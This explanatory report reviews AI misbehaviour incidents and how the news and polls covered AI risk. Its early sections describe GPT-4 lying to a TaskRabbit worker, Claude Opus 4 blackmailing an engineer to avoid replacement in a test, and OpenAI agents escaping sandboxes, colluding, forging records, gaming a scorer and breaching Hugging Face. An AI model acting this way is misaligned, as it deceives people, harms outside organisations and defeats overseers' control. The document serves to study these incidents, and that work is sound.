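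### The CAPTCHA and the blackmail test

A month later OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4, and newspapers around the world repeated one story from it. GPT-4 had messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

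The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, ran this test to see whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. GPT-4 could not operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions and passed messages back and forth. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell read the centre's record of the test and found that the researcher had also suggested using TaskRabbit. The system card itself mentions that GPT-4 was prompted to reason out loud when it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot.

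The popular version, in which a program hits an obstacle and decides to hire a human, credits GPT-4 with work the researcher did. But nobody seems to have supplied the excuse about poor eyesight. GPT-4 told that successful lie because it helped with its assigned task. This shows that GPT-4 can lie to complete a task, but one conversation isn't enough to establish how often it would.

The blackmail test in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence because Anthropic ran it many times. The model played an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and it attempted blackmail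 in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable.

Anthropic had designed the fictional scenario to make blackmail tempting, and the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. The 84% blackmail rate applies to that scenario, not to every attempt to switch the model off. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, Anthropic reported, it strongly preferred ethical ones such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article explained the set-up, but someone who read only the headline might think the model had threatened Anthropic's own engineers.

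People can reasonably disagree about how much this matters. A sceptic could say that the emails read like the start of a thriller and the model simply continued the story. But when a model can send emails, continuing the story this way means committing blackmail. It matters more whether the model does this when it treats the situation as real. Anthropic examined this in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which tested a similar scenario on 16 models from several developers and found that most of them attempted blackmail. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test.

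That comparison counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they are playing along. However, Anthropic did not randomly assign what the model wrote about its situation, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also said it had not seen this sort of behaviour in real use. A year later, that was much harder to say about AI agents in general.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

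Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can work through a long task without a person approving each step. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

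OpenAI had been running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a known flaw in a practice target and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof of success. The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed environments with no direct route to the internet. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI said it had run the models without the safeguards its products use to block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. There were two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The other, which did most of the damage, was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

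OpenAI also let outside investigators examine about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. The investigators rely mostly on this text when they describe what agents "believed" or "wanted".

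The trouble began with impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw did not give an attacker a way in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

On 8 July an agent stuck on such a task started leaving messages for other agents through an internal service that they all used to install software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Of the tens of thousands of agents running, about 1,200 eventually used this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

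At that point the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a grader would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent several days trying to fool this grader, though Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI ran no such check.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they were looking for records that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents used these and several software flaws to get into the company's production systems. About 700 agents took part. By OpenAI's account, they ran their own code on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours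 after first getting in. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

#### Motive and knowledge

OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues thought the main motive was to understand the scorer. They had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 showed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, but their interpretation makes sense because many of the agents had already concluded that their task had no solution to steal. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and there was no sign that their goal was to damage Hugging Face.

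The agents recognized, however, that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server and not Hugging Face. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But such hesitation very rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

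Around 95% of the 700 agents were copies of the same research model, so they didn't make 700 independent decisions. The number still shows that the behaviour wasn't a fluke of a single run. Given an impossible task and a message board full of other agents, this model would usually join in.

OpenAI traced the tendency partly to training. When a task did not work as intended, agents sometimes completed it by probing parts of the system they were not supposed to touch, and training rewarded them for the result. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. This is evidence of intent in the limited sense used here, a learned habit of passing a task by any available means.

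The habit did not look much like the survival instinct of science fiction. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that the others could learn about the scorer. Most of these volunteers had reason to think they had already failed, so they gave up little by volunteering. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful forgeries. In the reasoning investigators saw, the aim was always to deceive the automated scorer, never a person.

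These findings warrant caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential material from their report. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad outline is much more reliable than the details because OpenAI's records and Hugging Face's own reconstruction also support it.

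### How the news compared with the primary reports

Three articles from different stages show how the story changed as it spread. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) appeared on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Fortune (2026) returned to the story a week later, after Hugging Face had published its technical account. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) came out in November, when both August reports were public.

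| Claim in the news | What was accurate | What was added or omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Axios: OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" pre-release model | More than one OpenAI model took part | OpenAI later called the other model a research prototype of similar scale, not intended for release |
| Fortune: the models wanted answers to a test | OpenAI gave the same explanation | Investigators later found that the scorer mattered more |
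| Fortune: the AI "didn't know it was hacking" | The agents were working on a task and had no evident wish to do damage | Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task |
| Associated Press: OpenAI's system hacked another company "on its own" | Nobody ordered the attack | No mention that the agents were taking a hacking test, with safeguards off and some tasks impossible |
| Associated Press: an "AI agent" escaped and broke in | Agents did leave the sandbox and enter Hugging Face's systems | About 700 agents took part |

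Some of these mistakes make the story less frightening. Fortune made the agents seem more innocent than they were, probably because Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done but not the reasoning behind it. The Associated Press left out the scale of the attack, which would have made the story more alarming. It also left out that, for the test, the company had told its AI to practise hacking and had turned off the safeguards. Those facts make the break-in easier to understand than if an AI had simply "escaped".

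Some coverage was accurate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signals, and OpenAI's report supports this. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software-installation service. It made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared.

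### Other incidents in 2026

In July The Decoder reported that Anthropic had described incidents similar to the break-in, in which agents left their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests it had misconfigured.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, as summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI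 After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then.

California's complaint against OpenAI counts more than 80 losses of control, which need not involve an outside victim. A summary line in Katz (2026), *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, mentions more than 80 escapes and "unauthorized cyberattacks" in the same sentence, so a hurried reader could think there had been 80 attacks. Outsiders can't check how serious most of the incidents were. California blames OpenAI for this, and Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's accusation that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested any of these claims.

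On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly got out of its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run reportedly continued for two hours before a person stepped in. According to Bonta, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI also said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If both accounts are true, the problem continued after OpenAI's first round of fixes.

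In a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. Each side has a legal interest in its account. Both accounts can be true, because a company can be careless with a kind of system that nobody yet knows how to make reliable.

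### Real harm without superintelligence

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, a week after it had ended. This was a loss of control in the ordinary sense. Skeptics of the alarm about AI could previously point out that the frightening examples were all conversations, tests or predictions. The forgers OpenAI feared in 2019 never appeared in large numbers, the engineer in the blackmail story was fictional, and Claude Mythos Preview attacked a simulated network. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against the view that public alarm rests only on hypotheticals.

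The harm was modest, though. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and the result is less reassuring than it seems because developers regularly test their most capable models without those protections.

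None of this amounts to superintelligence, which would have to extend to virtually every field. The agents were very good at computer security, but they made some poor decisions even there. Besides their mistake about the imaginary grader, they confidently predicted system resets that never came, and one agent urged another to try an experiment that seems to have ended its run permanently. They had found no general way past the scorer by 13 July, but this is weaker evidence of their limits than it seems. Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and nobody knows what they would have managed with more time.

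The best argument on the other side is based on Wijk and colleagues' view that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. Bostrom's definition of "collective superintelligence" allows for a group of many lesser minds, but the group must far outperform any existing intelligence across many very general domains, while these agents put a great deal of effort into cheating on one test.

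The incident is also a poor guide to the odds of a catastrophe. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in November that he considered the probability of an existential disaster from AI "close to zero", even though his own company had been the victim. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) pointed out that this was a personal estimate, and that measuring failures like these does not show how likely a future catastrophe is. Even calculating the rate of ordinary break-ins would require knowing how many agents had worked under similar conditions and stayed inside their sandboxes, and no company has published that number.

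## How the news covered AI around releases

A few misleading articles, like those about GPT-2 and the Hugging Face break-in, can't show how common such articles are, because people tend to remember and repeat the most striking ones. To find out what is typical, researchers use content analysis, in which they collect a large set of texts by a fixed rule and count what is in them.

Researchers begin by choosing the outlets, dates and search words. They then write a codebook, which defines when an article counts as, for example, presenting AI as a danger. Two people, called coders, usually label some of the same texts independently to check how much the results depend on who is reading. Raw agreement can be misleading. If each coder labelled 90% of articles "no danger" at random, the two would still agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure that corrects for this, is 0 when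 coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree on everything. For large collections, software does most of the counting, either by matching words against a list or by analysing whole sentences.

A content analysis describes only the texts themselves. It normally gives a front-page story the same weight as an article that almost nobody opened, and it takes an experiment to show whether either one changed a reader's mind.

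### The six months before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage from the six months after. They chose 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, such as the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, and left out sites that require a subscription. Google searches gave them 15,539 articles, and they discarded 4,827 of these as duplicates or near-duplicates. Some duplicates appeared only because the searches overlapped, but others were the same article republished with minor changes, which fits Lipton's complaint that most GPT-2 stories derived from a few originals. After further cleaning, 5,846 articles mentioned AI.

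The biggest change was in volume, which rose from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, a little more than sixfold. The paper's abstract gives a tenfold rise, which doesn't match these averages. Even sixfold may be too high, because Google may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months.

Other evidence confirms that coverage grew, though. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) used a news database to count articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The number peaked in 2019, declined, then surged in 2023. GPT-3 came out during the decline, so a new model does not always bring more coverage.

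Ryazanov and colleagues analyzed the articles' content with software that identifies "semantic frames", the types of situation that sentences describe. These are narrower than frames in Entman's sense. In "doctors warned patients about AI", the frame is a warning, the doctors are the speaker and AI is the topic. The share of articles containing at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it.

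Part of that rise may be an effect of length. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after, so later articles had more chances to include a danger frame. Measuring danger frames as a share of all frames avoids this problem, and that share rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%. The share of warnings tripled, but the frame that the word "problem" usually triggers became less common, and Ryazanov and colleagues could not explain why.

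A sentence can contain a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, as in "AI could help doctors catch a deadly cancer." Two coders therefore read 200 danger sentences from each period and judged what part AI played. Both found a large rise in the share that presented AI as the source of danger, from 35% in the earlier period to 64% in the later one by one coder's count, and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. They agreed on more than three-quarters of the sentences, compared with roughly half expected by chance.

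The coders read only sentences that the software had already linked with danger, so these percentages do not mean that two-thirds of AI coverage presented AI as dangerous.

Much of the new worry was about ordinary wrongdoing, such as email fraud and cheating on school exams. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats also rose, from 13% to 28% of danger sentences by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. They account for about half of the overall rise by the first count and two-fifths by the second. Readers could take an unspecified "AI threat" to mean a superintelligence, but the share of articles that mentioned AGI stayed at about 1.9% (15 articles before the launch and 100 after it).

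Ryazanov and colleagues also looked for sentences that put AI in a human role, such as thinking or speaking. After the launch, these fell from 3.22% of sentences about AI to 2.33%. One reason is that before the launch, more than a fifth of them came from a single cliché, in which an image generator shows what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. The count also covered only sentences about "AI", so it would have missed "ChatGPT said". When the researchers examined ChatGPT separately, the roles it appeared in most often mostly involved communication. The number of humanizing sentences about AI still rose from 190 to 1,011, so someone reading the news at random would have met them far more often after the launch, even though they made up a smaller share of sentences about AI.

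These findings don't show that ChatGPT alone caused the change, and Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that it did. Their second period also includes Roose's conversation with Sydney, the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter, and it ends the day after the extinction statement. The people who issued warnings that spring may have contributed as much to the tripling of warnings as the chatbot did.

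### Seven years of American coverage

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna (Paluch, 2026), covers a longer period, using 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Paluch preregistered the study, filing the hypotheses and methods before running the main analysis, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most striking results.

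Paluch measured tone with LIWC, a program that compares the words in a text with lists of positive and negative words. Tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, although Paluch had predicted a rise. (A standard deviation measures how widely the articles' scores vary.) Over seven years the fall adds up to about 0.22 standard deviations, which hardly any reader would notice. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average article at the end of 2024 was more negative than about 59% of articles at the start of 2018, compared with 50% if tone had not changed.

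Although the general vocabulary of the coverage became a little gloomier over the same years, words about a promising future became slightly more common relative to words about a threatening one. Politically centrist outlets accounted for most of this relative increase.

Paluch also looked for sudden reactions to the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. For each release, Paluch fitted one trend line to tone in the 30 days before and another to the 30 days after, then tested whether the slopes differed. The slope changed significantly only for GPT-3. Tone had been level or slightly rising before its release, and afterwards it fell by 0.028 standard deviations a day.

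GPT-3 may not have caused that fall. Its developers published their paper on 28 May 2020, but most of the public heard of the model later that year. In the weeks between, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their sales of facial recognition software to police. Articles about those restrictions would have contained many negative words and often the phrase "artificial intelligence". The fall is also suspiciously large. At that rate, it would reach 0.84 standard deviations in thirty days, almost four times the decline over the whole seven years, so if the fall was real, it cannot have lasted.

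For ChatGPT, Paluch found no significant change overall, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a shift almost as steep as GPT-3's, so a real change can't be ruled out. The overall figure may also combine opposite reactions, since the trend in tone turned upward in left-leaning and centrist outlets and downward in right-leaning ones.

These political comparisons should be treated with caution. The same method gives centrist outlets a slope change of 0.258 standard deviations a day around GPT-1. For that to be true, their average tone would have had to move by nearly four standard deviations within a month, either before the release or after it. A small number of articles is a more likely explanation than a real change in tone.

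### How both results can be right

The two studies measured different things, so their findings about ChatGPT may not conflict. Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage became more alarmed, while Paluch found no clear change in tone.

Tone scores based on word lists don't capture who is doing what. "AI helps police catch fraudsters" and "AI helps fraudsters avoid police" would get nearly the same score because they contain nearly the same words. The largest change that Ryazanov and colleagues found was of this kind, in that AI went from being portrayed as the remedy to being portrayed as the source of the harm. A single tone score can also stay flat when positive and negative language increase together. According to Paluch, Jain and Ranganathan found such a joint increase in technology-focused news after 2022.

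Comparing slopes can also miss a sudden change in tone. Suppose that tone is steady for a month, drops by half a standard deviation on the day of a release, and then stays at the new level. Every later article is gloomier than it would have been, but the trend is flat both before and after the release, so a test for a difference in slope would not detect the drop. Ryazanov and colleagues compared levels, which would detect it.

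Paluch's study period for ChatGPT ended on 30 December 2022, before the alarming events of the following spring. Paluch also selected articles differently, searching for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence" and excluding opinion pieces. That search would miss articles that used only "AI" or "ChatGPT", and such articles probably became more common just as the chatbot arrived.

Ryazanov and colleagues provide more direct evidence than Paluch on whether journalists began to present AI as more dangerous, because people read the sentences and judged AI's role in them. Paluch's result limits how quickly and broadly this change could have happened. Most likely, coverage grew very fast after ChatGPT's launch and came to present AI as more dangerous over several months, without the overall tone becoming sharply more negative.

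### How much coverage concerns existential risk

The dangers of AI include much more than extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) distinguished extinction from other dangers in 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that reported a negative impact of AI, summarize each impact and sort the summaries into categories. GPT-4o found negative impacts in 16,312 articles, or 38%.

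Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of those 16,312 articles, or about 2.8% of all the AI articles. Half of the articles with negative impacts covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Environmental harm appeared in 1.86%, far less often than existential risk. Allaham and colleagues concluded that news media seemed more concerned with present, tangible harms than with superintelligence.

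The figure of 7.24% is approximate. Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o against 1,060 impacts that two of them had sorted by hand, and kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the human-labelled examples. In some of these categories, more than a third of GPT-4o's labels disagreed with the human ones, although many of the disagreements were defensible. They also had to leave out most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls. With errors of this size, the true figure could easily be 5% or 10%, but it is unlikely that the press wrote mostly about extinction.

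The share was higher in Europe (9.0%) than in North America (6.7%). Across all countries, it was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). It was 23.1% in right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but they made up only a small part of the sample there.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same researchers then applied a different list of risks to 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common group overall, but right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to misuse by malicious people. This supports the broad picture but doesn't independently confirm it, because both samples come from the same news database and the same months.

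Opinion pages seem to give extinction more space. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish opinion articles published from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Eleven, or 15%, made long-term or existential risk part of their main argument, and one of these accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Another 31 argued about short-term risks, and 32 did not make risk a main argument.

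Bruinsma and colleagues started with the impression that the media had given much attention to human extinction since the pause letter. In their sample, coverage of short-term risks grew much faster than coverage of extinction. A single coder seems to have judged each article, so no one checked the borderline cases. With only 74 articles, classifying a few differently would noticeably change the percentages.

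Before ChatGPT, the subject was even rarer in leading American newspapers. Vicsek and colleagues had coders read 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and usually appeared when someone was criticizing them as unrealistic. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough.

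| Study | Texts | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues | Articles reporting a negative impact of AI, 27 countries, 2022–2024 | Existential risks | 7.24% (about 2.8% of all AI articles) |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | AI articles on 18 popular sites, 2022–2023 | Any mention of AGI | About 1.9% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish opinion articles about AI, 2000–2023 | Long-term or existential risk as a core argument | 15% |
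| Vicsek and colleagues | AI articles in three leading US newspapers, 2021–2022 | A threat to humanity's existence | A few of 208 |

These samples all end before 2025, so they do not include coverage of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra or the attack on Hugging Face. A later count of existential coverage could be higher because journalists wrote more about extinction, or because they wrote more about real losses of control, which Allaham and colleagues classed as existential when the feared result was something like war or cyber conflict. A researcher would have to count the two separately before concluding that the press was writing more about extinction.

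### Promotion, criticism and who gets quoted

A common complaint about AI journalism is that it favors the industry rather than spreading fear of AI. In a 2018 report on the British press, Brennen and colleagues called the subject "an industry-led debate", and later researchers cite the report for the worry that companies' views crowd out those of academics, activists and the public. Ryazanov and colleagues also cite work by the same group on British and American news over 30 years, in which the ten most quoted AI scholars received 70% of the space given to such experts. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which Dandurand and others argue that major news organizations were reluctant to cover AI controversies, partly because Canada was promoting the industry as a national project.

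The study of the three American newspapers gives the most detailed evidence. About three-quarters of the 208 articles quoted someone who worked for a company, while activists appeared in only eight. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37%.

That lead for benefits comes largely from the Wall Street Journal, which supplied 100 of the articles. Benefits dominated in 58% of them. At the Washington Post, costs dominated in half of the articles and benefits in 29%. The New York Times also leaned slightly towards costs. If each newspaper counted equally, the averages would be about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

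Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion. They counted company staff as having a stake, along with university researchers who were developing the product.

| People quoted | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
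| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The pattern is strong, but the choice of sources may not cause it. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and one investigating a biased algorithm will call its critics. The subject of the article then determines both the sources and the tone. Journalists can also quote only interested parties and remain critical. In the New York Times, 38% of such articles still emphasized costs, because the reporters voiced their own objections.

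These newspapers also contained little grandiose promotion. Most articles did not use the language of revolution or disappointment, and disappointment was the more common of the two. Enthusiastic claims usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry.

ChatGPT may have changed this balance. Leadership frames, which mostly involve executives, politicians and officials, rose from 0.62% to 1.06% of all frames in Ryazanov and colleagues' collection. They suspect that the industry's dominance increased, but they did not check who made the statements, and the leadership frame includes both company heads and heads of government. Studies also disagree about the overall balance between positive coverage and emphasis on risk. According to Vicsek and colleagues, Roe and Perkins found more emphasis on risk in British headlines from early 2023, while a preprint by Karanouh argued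 that positive coverage still dominated.

Academics wrote eight of the eleven Swedish articles about long-term danger from AI, teams from universities and companies wrote two, and someone from industry wrote one. No academic computer scientist argued in any of them that AI poses a long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four. In a debate this small, one author can account for much of the apparent alarm.

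From May 2023, a journalist who relied entirely on company sources could write a frightening article as easily as a flattering one. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement that month, whereas in 2021 and 2022 people with a stake in an AI product had mostly talked about its benefits.

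## What opinion polls show

Poll results on AI depend heavily on the question. A writer could cite real polls from 2026 to claim either that most Americans fear for human survival or that hardly any of them treat AI as a priority.

### Concern, likelihood, timing and salience

Polls about dangerous AI measure four different things: how much the prospect troubles people (concern), how probable they think it is (judged likelihood), how soon they think it will come (expected timing), and where AI ranks among their concerns (salience).

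On 3 April 2023 the market research firm YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank, objected that people could interpret the question as asking how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could truthfully answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible.

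Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans separate questions about worry and likelihood. YouGov had also run a second poll of 1,000 people, which included a question about likelihood.

| What Americans said in April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race (no time limit) | YouGov | 44% |
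| Worry at least a fair amount about AI's negative effects in daily life | Rethink Priorities | 28% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

All of these answers date from the same month, so most of the gap between 46% and 4% must come from differences between the questions. Shortening the deadline from 50 years to 10 more than halved the share of people who considered extinction at least moderately likely.

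People can expect superhuman AI soon without fearing it. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 U.S. adults, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. The institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, first gave respondents a short description of "superhuman AI", and some may have had no opinion about its arrival before reading it.

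The gap between how many people think an AI catastrophe is likely and how many consider AI a top issue is especially wide. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

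By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two priorities. They make up less than a tenth of those who thought extinction likely and about a third of those who ranked AI that highly. These fractions are approximate because the poll figures are rounded, but most voters who prioritized AI seem to have had some other reason.

Saying that voters "don't care" overstates the result, because when a question allows only two answers, an issue that a voter ranks third looks the same as one ranked thirtieth. Voters may also put the cost of living first because they expect extinction to come much later, or because they doubt that any candidate could prevent it. Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly.

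Open-ended questions measure which risks people think of without being shown a list. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids.

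When YouGov offered Britons a list of causes in 2023, about 17% chose AI. Respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each instead of three, which should have lowered the figure, so seeing AI on the list probably makes people more likely to choose it. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may leave it out for fear of looking silly. The second reason would be an example of the reputational pressure that Kuran and Sunstein described, though here it would hide worry instead of spreading it.

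### The American polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, pollsters could ask about recent news such as Astra and the findings on the Hugging Face attack. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure for concern, with 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

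CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll taken after the Hugging Face attack, also found that most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more were worried that people would use the models to harm others.

In two polls, roughly a third of Americans saw a large risk that AI would destroy humanity, though headlines made opinion sound more settled than it was. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the American results of a poll that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico. 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* counts all three groups as fearful, although the question was about risk. Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37%, close to the 33% who saw a "high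 risk" of extinction in a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Polls about the speed of AI development vary in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that 64% chose "too fast". The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% said slowing down would be a good thing. Politico reported 48% support for pausing the development of more advanced models. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, yet 30% of Quinnipiac respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. These answers are compatible because a temporary, conditional stop is a much milder proposal than giving up AI.

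| Poll | Who paid for or ran it | Dates and sample (US adults) | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
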